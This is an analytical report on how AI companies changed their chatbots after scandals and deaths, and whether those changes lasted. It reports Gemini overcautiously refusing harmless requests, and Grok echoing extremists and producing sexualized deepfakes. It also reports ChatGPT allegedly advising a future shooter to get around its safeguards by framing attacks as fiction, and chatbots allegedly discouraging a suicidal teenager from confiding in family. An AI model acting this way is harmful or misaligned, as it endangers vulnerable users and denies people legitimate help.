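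Four days later, Microsoft raised the cap to six exchanges per conversation, and further increases brought it to 30 by early June 2023. The original limit therefore fails the first test, though a looser one replaced it. It did better on the second test than a blocked word would have, because it restricted the long conversations in which the model went wrong, but it did not change how the model behaved in them. The New York Times grouped it with Google's missing label as an example of companies blocking off a faulty feature instead of fixing it.

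The third test has no good independent measurement. In February 2024, users posted disturbing replies from the same chatbot, by then renamed Copilot. It had told a person with post-traumatic stress disorder that it did not care whether they lived or died. Microsoft said people had written prompts to get around its safety systems, and it strengthened its filters. A few screenshots show that the problem could still occur, but not how often.

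### Gemini's images of people

Google's next incident came from an earlier attempt at a fix. Image generators tend to draw mostly white people unless the user asks for something else, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. In February 2024, users found that it did this even when they asked for historical figures, such as German soldiers from the Second World War, whom it drew as Black and Asian. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024), in Fortune, reported that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". Google paused all images of people on February 22, three weeks after launching the feature.

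Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that the tuning had not allowed for requests that clearly should not show a range of people, and that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Both are overcorrections, in which the remedy for one harm causes another.

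Google's pause on generating images of people lasted about six months. In late August 2024, the company began to restore the feature with a new model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Google still refused to generate photorealistic images of identifiable people or any images of minors.

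Google did not intend the pause to last, so the tests apply more fairly to the repaired version. The repair probably addressed the cause, since Raghavan had identified a specific fault and Google reported work on testing, though the announcement gave no results.

An independent audit suggests that the older problem has returned, at least in one version of the product. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) requested 1,600 images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a later Google model. The prompts named no sex, race or age, only "a person", "someone", "an individual" or "a human being". Face-analysis software classified 95.9% of the people as white, none as Black or Asian, and 93.7% as women. For OpenAI's image model, it classified a similar share as white (96.9%), but 70.6% as men.

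The audit has some limits. Software that guesses race from a face makes mistakes, and a separate measurement of skin color found more variety in Google's images than in OpenAI's. Balestri also used the version Google offers to software developers, and the Gemini app may add its own instructions. Balestri did not test requests for historical images, so the audit can't show whether Google fixed the fault that caused the scandal.

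Still, Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players would probably not want to see only one ethnicity, and the 2026 model does badly by that standard. Google may have weakened its correction after the scandal, or the new model may never have had one. Researchers would need results from the same test on the 2024 version to tell which explanation is right.

### Grok's repeated fixes

xAI's chatbot Grok had three scandals in less than nine months, each followed by an announced fix.

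On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. It promised to publish the prompt, stop employees from changing it without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

On July 8, less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed a code update that had been live for 16 hours. The update contained instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people, so Grok echoed extremist users. xAI removed the code and published a new system prompt.

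The May fix addressed who could change Grok's instructions. The July failure came from xAI's own update, so a rule against unauthorized changes could not have prevented it, but testing each change on hostile posts before release might have.

The third scandal was the wave of sexualized images around the start of 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million of them on X in about ten days, including about 23,000 of children. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Virginia cites this estimate in a lawsuit. xAI responded with the paywall and then the block on sexualized edits of real people.

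#### Where the image restrictions stand

The ban was still official policy on November 23, 2026, when X's safety team said that neither X nor Grok allows sexual material showing minors or explicit pictures of real people without their consent. But when xAI announced the block in January, Musk wrote that Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults for users who had turned on adult content.

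Enforcement has been less reliable than the policy. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 WIRED found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly. The company had not removed these images five months after the block, though some may have been made before it, so they do not prove that Grok was still making them.

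Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, on November 23. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports Virginia's claims that people could still make abusive images after the paywall and that its investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the state sued. The company replied that users had deliberately evaded its safeguards and that it had tightened them. No court has ruled on either claim.

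The block is therefore on course to pass the first test in January 2027, at least formally. Whether it passes the second depends on the cause. xAI treats the images as misuse by customers. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children. The states allege that Musk and colleagues removed standard safeguards to attract users. Virginia claims in its complaint that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). If the states are right, the cause was a business decision, and a filter would not change the incentive behind it.

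On the third test, the number of images has probably fallen far below the estimated three million in ten days. But the dozens of images WIRED found can't be compared with that estimate, because its reporters were looking for examples, not counting everything Grok produced.

The lawsuits could make the restriction last longer. xAI could have loosened its January rule at any time, but it would need a court's permission to loosen one imposed by injunction. SpaceX has a financial reason to take the lawsuits seriously. Before its stock market listing, it told investors that legal risks linked to Grok could exceed €460 million, according to Clubic.

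### The results together

| Change | In force a year later? | Addresses the cause? | Less harm in independent tests? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Photos: block on "gorilla" (2015) | Yes, for at least eight years | No | Yes, because the app no longer labels most primates |
| Tay: withdrawal (2016) | Yes | No | Not measured; its successor also gave offensive answers |
| Bing Chat: five-exchange cap (2023) | No, raised after four days | Partly | Not measured; disturbing replies in 2024 |
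| Gemini: pause and repair (2024) | Pause ended after six months | Probably | Not tested for historical images; mostly white people by default in 2026 |
| Grok: new controls and instructions (2025) | Unclear | Partly | Not measured; new scandals followed |
| Grok: block on sexualized edits (2026) | In force after ten months, unevenly | Disputed | Unclear; abusive images still online in June |

None of these changes clearly passes all three tests. These cases are famous partly because they went badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often such changes fail across the industry.

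An older case comes closer to a lasting change. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It was almost always right about lighter-skinned men, but its error rate for darker-skinned women exceeded 30%. The companies in the audit then updated their systems, and a 2019 follow-up study found much smaller gaps, as Balestri recounts. The audit gave the companies a specific error rate to reduce, and outsiders could measure it again, whereas Google could respond to the Google Photos scandal by avoiding a word.

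### When loosening a rule is an improvement

One objection to the first test is that it rewards companies for keeping bad rules. An emergency restriction is often crude because the company has had no time to build anything better. Mitchell supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, suspected in 2023 that Google and Apple could by then tell people from other primates but did not want to risk their reputations. If he was right, the block lasted more because the companies feared embarrassment than because it was needed for safety. Likewise, if Gemini still refused to draw any people, the rule would have lasted longer but the product would be worse.

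This objection is right about the original rule, but the protection should last the year whether or not the rule does.

However, a good loosening of a restriction looks the same from the outside as a bad one. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, 100,000 of them are long, and one long conversation in 1,000 turns disturbing. That makes 100 disturbing conversations a day. A strict cap on length prevents all of them. If the company retrains the model so that only one long conversation in 20,000 turns disturbing and then lifts the cap, there will be five a day, and 100,000 people can have the conversations they wanted. If it lifts the cap without retraining, there will be 100 again. The company could make the same announcement to users in both cases, and only the rate of disturbing conversations would differ.

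Microsoft's method of raising the cap in small steps was sensible in principle, because it let the company stop if the trouble returned. But four days is a short time to look for rare failures, and Microsoft's announcements did not include the failure rate at each cap. Google took six months over Gemini and named the faults it wanted to fix, which is a better sign, but it did not publish failure rates either.

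Companies also loosen rules for reasons unrelated to safety, such as customer complaints. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to its subscribers because they missed it, even though the model was no less sycophantic than before.

### Shocks and exceptions

The argument that company responses are mostly cosmetic is older than today's chatbots. *Public Platforms* (Ananny and Gillespie, 2016) describes a cycle on social media and other online platforms. A shock reveals something unacceptable about how a platform works. Users and journalists protest, regulators sometimes join in, and the company makes an exception to its normal practice. Then attention fades, and the company continues as before.

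The main example is Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high. When Hurricane Sandy closed New York's subway in October 2012, fares reportedly more than doubled in many cases. After protests, Uber stopped the surge, paid drivers twice their normal fee and gave up its own share, which reportedly cost it $100,000. But in a smaller storm that December, prices reportedly rose to eight times the normal fare.

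The state's attorney general investigated, and in July 2014 Uber agreed to limit surge prices during "abnormal disruptions of the market". It applied the limit across the United States but not abroad. In December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a shop in Sydney, and fares for people leaving the area rose to as much as four times normal. Uber again reversed course and offered free rides, refunds and an apology.

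Ananny and Gillespie think that such an exception changes little. It applies only in narrow circumstances, and the company usually sets its terms and can quietly undo it later. It may even strengthen the normal practice, since a limit on surge pricing in emergencies implies that surge pricing is fine the rest of the time. Uber's limit still allowed prices as high as those on the fourth most expensive day of the previous two months, and Ananny and Gillespie suspect that Uber chose a level that would rarely matter. Expressing public anger may also relieve the pressure for change, which makes it harder to win support for lasting regulation.

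Grok's first image restriction, a paywall, fits this description well. It limited who could ask Grok to edit photographs of strangers, but Grok still made the edits for paying users. The Google Photos block was an exception too, but Google never undid it.

*Public Platforms* also mentions Google Photos, and the example shows how little outsiders can see. Ananny and Gillespie wrote that, according to Google, the problem had gone away within a week because the algorithm was improving. Two years later, WIRED tested the service and found that Google had blocked the word.

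Ananny and Gillespie examined only one case in detail, and their other examples were already notorious. Their main case also supports a less bleak conclusion than the one they draw. Uber's improvised response to Sandy lasted a day or two, but its agreement with the attorney general produced a written nationwide rule. The failure in Sydney happened where that rule did not apply. Ananny and Gillespie consider such agreements weak because they seldom carry clear penalties, but this one did more than the outcry alone had.

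### Learning from failed rockets

Research on organizations offers more hope that they can learn from failure. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied attempts to launch rockets into orbit, where success and failure are easy to tell apart. The data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After one year, they also kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success.

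These percentages come from a statistical model that assumes knowledge fades at a steady rate. Under that assumption, half of the knowledge from a failure would remain after about six years, and half of that from a success after about eight months.

Madsen and Desai argue that organizations learn more from failure than success because failure makes people search for causes. In 2002, insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little about the foam. In January 2003, foam hit the shuttle Columbia during its launch. Columbia broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts, and the investigation recommended 29 changes. Foam loss had caused both events, but only the second counted as a failure. Desai advised organizations to study near misses (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School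 researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

However, the method behind this result can find learning where there is none. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a fixed 1% chance of failure, so that no learning could occur. They then applied the standard method, which predicts each outcome from the number of earlier successes and failures, and found strong evidence of learning from failure. Over many simulations, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one about half the time.

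Random data can look like a cycle of complacency and learning if we group attempts by the number of failures that came before them. Each group begins just after one failure and ends with the next. Because the failure always comes after all the successes in its group, failure seems to become more likely as successes accumulate. A new group then begins, and the failure seems to have reduced the risk.

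Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyze the rocket data, and they note that extra controls can weaken the problem. But when they applied a better method to liver transplant data, they found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failure. Madsen and Desai's idea remains plausible, but the 89% figure is too uncertain to rely on.

### Learning, then forgetting

Other researchers found that organizations forget the lessons of a failure over time. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) developed their theory from the losses of the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, then tested it on companies that introduced drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Of 146 companies, 48 had a serious error in that period, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations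 Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). A serious error was the withdrawal of a drug for safety reasons, the regulator's rejection of a new drug, or a prominent new warning on a drug's label.

After such an error, companies moved effort from innovation to safety. They applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. Over time the effect weakened, and other priorities returned and led to new errors. Haunschild and colleagues say companies forget because of staff turnover, new executives, reorganization, investor pressure and the complacency that follows a long period without errors. Polidoro said no company in the data managed to focus strongly on both innovation and safety at once.

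Patents and trials are indirect measures of attention. A regulator that rejects a drug may also demand more tests, so some of the shift toward safety may have been required. In that case, the shift would have faded partly because the demand ended.

Both results can be true, because Madsen and Desai looked at whether later rockets failed, while Haunschild and colleagues looked at where companies put their effort. A redesigned part keeps working after the engineers have moved to other projects, but extra caution lasts only as long as managers are willing to fund it.

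NASA lost Challenger because a seal in a booster joint failed in cold weather. It redesigned the joint and became more cautious, but only the redesign lasted. The seals caused no further accident before the shuttles retired in 2011. By 2003, though, managers had again grown used to a known fault, this time falling foam.

How much a company learns also depends on the kind of failure. A rocket explosion is obvious within minutes, but a drug's side effects may take years to emerge and have several possible causes. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* (Garzón-Vico, Rosier and colleagues, 2019) found that only failures late in development improved a company's later results, and that success helped more than failure did. Late failures are more expensive, so companies may have more reason to examine them closely.

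Chatbot failures are mostly more like drug failures than rocket failures, because their causes are hard to identify. A racist post is obvious, but its cause may be the training data, the system prompt or a user's prompt designed to provoke it. xAI gave a different explanation for each of Grok's scandals.

AI companies also replace their products much faster than NASA did. A filter or a set of corrected training examples may not suit the next model, so even a real repair can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. A test carries over more easily, because staff, including those who joined after the scandal, can run it on every new model. But someone has to keep running it and have the authority to delay a release when the result is bad.

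## What did companies change after chatbots were linked to deaths?

The failures at Google, Microsoft and xAI had little in common, so the companies' responses are hard to compare. Since 2024, reports have linked chatbots from Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta to deaths. The products were similar and the reports came close together, so these cases are the most complete test so far of whether public attention changes a company's rules.

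Most of the families' claims about the chatbots' role are unproven. Character.AI settled its best-known case, and the suits against OpenAI were pending in December 2026, so no court had decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths.

### Character.AI and the Garcia suit

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, many of them made by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it heavily and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit* summarizes her claim that a chatbot drew him into sexualized conversations and prompted him to kill himself.

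Character.AI tightened its rules in stages over the following year:

- October 22, 2024. On the day of the lawsuit, the company promised to make sexual content less likely for minors, to remind users that the characters are not real people, and to notify anyone who had been chatting for an hour. It had already added a pop-up with a crisis line.
- December 2024. Days after two families in Texas sued, it announced a separate, more cautious model for teenagers.
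- March 2025. It introduced a weekly email that showed parents how long their child had spent on the service and with which characters, but not what they had said.
- October 29, 2025. It announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then they had a daily limit, which started at two hours and shrank.

The early steps changed what the chatbot said and what parents knew, while the last one barred minors from the main feature. Such a step is unusual, as companies in the AIAAIC data ended a product or feature after fewer than 4% of incidents. The ban was also a smaller loss for Character.AI than it might seem, because minors made up less than 10% of its users, according to its chief executive.

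Garcia's lawsuit became more dangerous for the company in May 2025, when a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants settled four other cases at the same time. Because Garcia's case settled, the next company to be sued could not tell from it which protections a court would consider sufficient.

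### OpenAI and the Raine suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT coached him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but nobody intervened.

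OpenAI denies responsibility for the teenager's death. In a court filing reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The two sides' figures are compatible because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still continue the conversation.

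On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and said that parental controls were coming. On September 16, the day Raine's father and Garcia testified in the Senate, OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) set out a plan to estimate users' ages. The parental controls launched on September 29. OpenAI was still building the age-estimation system in October, when its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described a more protected version of ChatGPT for anyone identified as under 18. In December, OpenAI added rules for teenage users to its Model Spec, according to Curry's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (2025). It began introducing age prediction in most countries in January 2026.

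The parental controls let a parent adjust settings after linking accounts with a teenager. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), parents cannot read the conversations. They may get an alert in rare cases, when the automated system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. A teenager has to accept the link, so the controls probably do least for those who are hiding their use of ChatGPT. Age prediction is meant to cover this gap, since it works without a parent's involvement.

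#### The lawsuits in late 2026

A California judge combined the Raine suit with 12 others for pretrial purposes in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33. The central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that it is a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, under which a maker may have to pay for harm from a defect even if the maker was not careless. The Raine plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

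One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, after the main protections had been introduced. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, that its talk of philosophy had convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. According to The San Francisco Focal, the family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

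If the family's account is right, either OpenAI's system failed to recognize him as a minor or its protections for minors did not keep him safe, and each fault would need a different fix. A single case cannot show how often the protections work, and cases in which they worked would never reach a court.

### Meta's chatbot guidelines

Pressure on Meta began with a leaked copy of its internal chatbot standards, which listed romantic or sensual conversations with children as acceptable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. The company confirmed that the document was genuine and called those passages mistakes. It removed them after Reuters asked about them but before Reuters published parts of the document on August 14, 2025.

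The same day, Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had been impaired since a stroke. In March 2025, he set out to meet a flirtatious Meta chatbot that had told him it was real, fell on the way, and died of his injuries. Most of the public reaction concerned the children, as did Meta's changes.

Two weeks after the report, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or potentially inappropriate romantic subjects with teenagers. It also limited which characters teenagers could use. In October it announced that parents would be able to switch off their children's private chats with AI characters. In January 2026, before those controls were ready, it said it was suspending teenagers' access to all the characters, though they could still use Meta's general assistant.

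A reporter's questions were enough to get the passages removed, which makes this the clearest case here of publicity changing a rule without a court or regulator. But deleting a few lines from a document is easy. By the time Meta promised to retrain its chatbots, a senator had opened an investigation and 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about child safety. The suspension came shortly before a trial in New Mexico over children's safety on Meta's platforms.

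### The federal inquiry and California's law

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. The FTC used its power to study an industry, which lets it demand documents without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry did not require any company to change its product, but the answers could later support an enforcement case.

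California went further with SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must have and publish a procedure to keep their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including a referral to crisis services. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year on their crisis referrals. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

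Some of what the law requires was already normal practice. In 2024, Character.AI had promised a notice after an hour of use, and OpenAI had introduced break reminders on August 4, 2025, three weeks before the Raine suit. The law mostly stops companies from quietly dropping such features in California. State Senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill in January 2025, after Garcia's lawsuit and before Raine's. It was well advanced when the second wave of attention arrived, which fits Kingdon's observation that a policy window favors existing proposals.

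Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, and he objected that it might amount to a ban. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced its own ban for minors. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators in its explanation. The day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a federal bill to prohibit AI companions for minors.

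Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The suits share long identical passages but are in separate state courts, so OpenAI could face different rulings on the same conduct.

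### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. Ten days later, the public learned that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's misuse scans had detected the account and that OpenAI had not told the police.

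The suicide cases were about what a chatbot said to a vulnerable person. After Tumbler Ridge, the public also asked what a company should do with what it knows about a user. OpenAI said its reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning, its threshold for referring a user to the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the law firm that represents the Raine family, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police, but that leaders decided against it.

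Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on February 24. Two days later, the company made written commitments in a letter from O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy. It promised to:

- keep revising its criteria for police referrals with the Canadian government and outside experts
- set up a direct contact with Canadian police
- direct users in distress to local help
- get better at catching banned users who open new accounts

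According to the letter, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for alerting the police "several months ago". A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company could report them. O'Leary wrote that under the newer criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

OpenAI had changed an important rule before the shooting, but the change made no difference. The company apparently did not apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, and reviewing those old cases might have mattered more than announcing the rule. Van Rootselaar had also opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed. The company found it only after her name became public.

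Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). One family had already sued by then. Thirty more lawsuits followed around the start of September, which Eby blamed on OpenAI leaving mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

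In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). On December 3, the judge refused to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed and ordered most of them released on December 8 (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Conversations about weapons and explosives stay sealed for now. Outsiders will be able to compare OpenAI's account of what its reviewers saw with the released conversations.

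#### The October 2026 limits

OpenAI announced its broadest rules on violence on October 30, 2026, and said they would begin to take effect within weeks. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes three main changes. Teenagers no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even if nothing suggests they intend violence. Users of any age get less detail about past mass attacks and the attackers. ChatGPT can also end a conversation when someone appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly.

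The rule on past attacks applies whatever reason the user gives. According to The Canadian Press, the magazine Mother Jones had reported in September that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The rule would partly block that workaround. This match suggests that the case, or the reporting on it, shaped the rule, although OpenAI announced it only 16 days after the eight states sued.

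The limit on weapons information fits the case less well. Van Rootselaar was 18 at the time of the attack, so a system that judged her age correctly would not have applied the limit to her then. But according to the judge, she had identified herself as a minor in her conversations, so the system might have treated her as a teenager.

OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company has not committed to reporting any particular figures, such as account bans or errors in age prediction. This matters because outsiders depend on the figures OpenAI chooses to release. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 police referrals from July through September and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it gave no figure for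 any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser criteria raised the number. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users a year earlier, so referrals remain very rare, at roughly one for every four million users.

### How long did the changes take?

The table measures each company's response from the day the case became widely known.

| Case | Death or attack | Wide publicity | First announced change | A later, larger change |
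| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character.AI, Garcia suit | February 2024 | October 22, 2024, through the lawsuit | Same day | Ban on open-ended chat for minors, after 372 days |
| OpenAI, Raine suit | April 2025 | August 26, 2025, through the lawsuit | Same day | Age prediction, after 147 days |
| Meta, chatbot guidelines | March 2025 | August 14, 2025, through the Reuters report | Shortly before publication | Suspension of AI characters for teenagers, after 162 days |
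| OpenAI, Tumbler Ridge | February 2026 | February 20, 2026, through reports on the banned account | After 6 days | Limits on weapons information, after 252 days |

Every company announced something within a week of the publicity, but every larger change took almost five months or longer. The publicity itself often came long after the death, almost eight months in Setzer's case and four and a half in Raine's. The companies may not have known about the deaths during that time, since a chat log doesn't show why a user stopped writing. Families and journalists therefore largely determined when the companies acted.

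A lawsuit brings both publicity and legal pressure, so the first two cases cannot separate their effects. The other two separate them slightly better, because Meta deleted its passages in response to a reporter, and OpenAI made its Canadian commitments after ministers had threatened regulation but before most of the victims sued. Together, the four cases suggest that publicity is enough to prompt quick, easy changes, but that companies took features away from users only once courts or governments were involved.

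That may be too simple, because expensive changes also take longer to build. Character.AI needed a way to tell who was under 18 to enforce its ban, whatever the regulators did. Some of the changes might also have happened without these deaths. Britain began requiring age checks for certain online content in July 2025, and YouTube began estimating American users' ages that August. OpenAI would probably have needed some form of age prediction eventually, so the Raine suit may have mainly affected the timing.

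The clearest changes made before a lawsuit were Character.AI's crisis pop-up, OpenAI's break reminders, and the looser criteria for police referrals, all of which were small or invisible to the public. The looser criteria came before the Tumbler Ridge shooting but very likely after the Raine suit, and so under some legal pressure.

### Did the chatbots become safer?

On the day Raine's parents sued, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, published a test of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. They asked each chatbot 30 questions about suicide 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 replies, and had clinicians rate how risky each question was. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions in the highest risk category. In the next category down, ChatGPT gave a direct answer 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Each question was asked on its own, so the test could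 not detect the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI admitted that same day.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate came closest to a before-and-after comparison. In October 2025, it reported sending the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-4o and its replacement, GPT-5. It judged 52 of GPT-4o's replies harmful (43%) and 63 of GPT-5's (53%). With so few prompts, the difference could be due to chance, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large improvement.

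Later that month, OpenAI published results from its own evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 followed the company's policy in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the version released in August. OpenAI objected that the Center had tested the model through its interface for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections, and had not tested the company's latest changes.

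Both sets of results may be accurate. The Center tested the August model, which did worse in OpenAI's test too, and asked it for harmful information under various pretexts. OpenAI mainly tested how the model treats a person in distress. Neither tested the whole product as a teenager would use it, with age prediction and parental alerts in place. Progress since then has not been steady. In OpenAI's August 2026 test, one new model gave more unacceptable replies on self-harm than its predecessor.

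In March 2026, the Center and CNN published a test of how ten popular chatbots handle conversations about violence. Researchers posed as troubled teenagers in 18 scenarios that led toward an attack. Eight of the chatbots, including ChatGPT, were typically willing to help, and only Claude reliably discouraged the user. Meta said it had made a fix, and OpenAI and Google said they had since introduced new models. The testing took place before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so it provides a baseline for the October 2026 limits. Repeating the same scenarios would show whether those limits work.

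In the most recent independent assessment, in October 2026, Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The rating came more than a year after the Raine suit and about three weeks before OpenAI announced the new limits. It shows that testers could get bad answers, but not how often a teenager would get them, so it cannot show whether the product had improved since 2025.

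The companies' changes therefore meet the first of the three tests for a lasting improvement better than the third. OpenAI's parental controls are more than a year old, and the company has added to them. Since July 2026, it has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. There is still no independent evidence that the harm has fallen.

### Age checks and privacy

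A company that treats teenagers differently has to work out which users are teenagers, which requires information about every user. OpenAI estimates age from signals such as behavior. Adults misclassified as teenagers can confirm their age through Persona, an outside company that checks a selfie or an identity document.

Even a fairly accurate system would misplace many adults, because most users are adults. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10% of them under 18, and misjudges the age of one person in ten in each group. It would treat 1 million minors as adults and 9 million adults as minors. Half of the people in the teenage version would then be adults, who must either accept a restricted product or hand over a selfie or document.

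Identity documents collected for age checks can leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. When he announced the plan, Altman conceded that asking adults for identification compromises their privacy, but called it a worthy tradeoff for protecting teenagers. Most adults don't have to show a document, but only because OpenAI estimates their age by analyzing how they use ChatGPT.

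The state lawsuits accuse OpenAI both of collecting too much data from children and of failing to take proper steps to find out who is a child. A company could reduce the conflict between these demands by deleting age documents immediately and publishing its error rates, which would at least show how many adults are mistaken for children.

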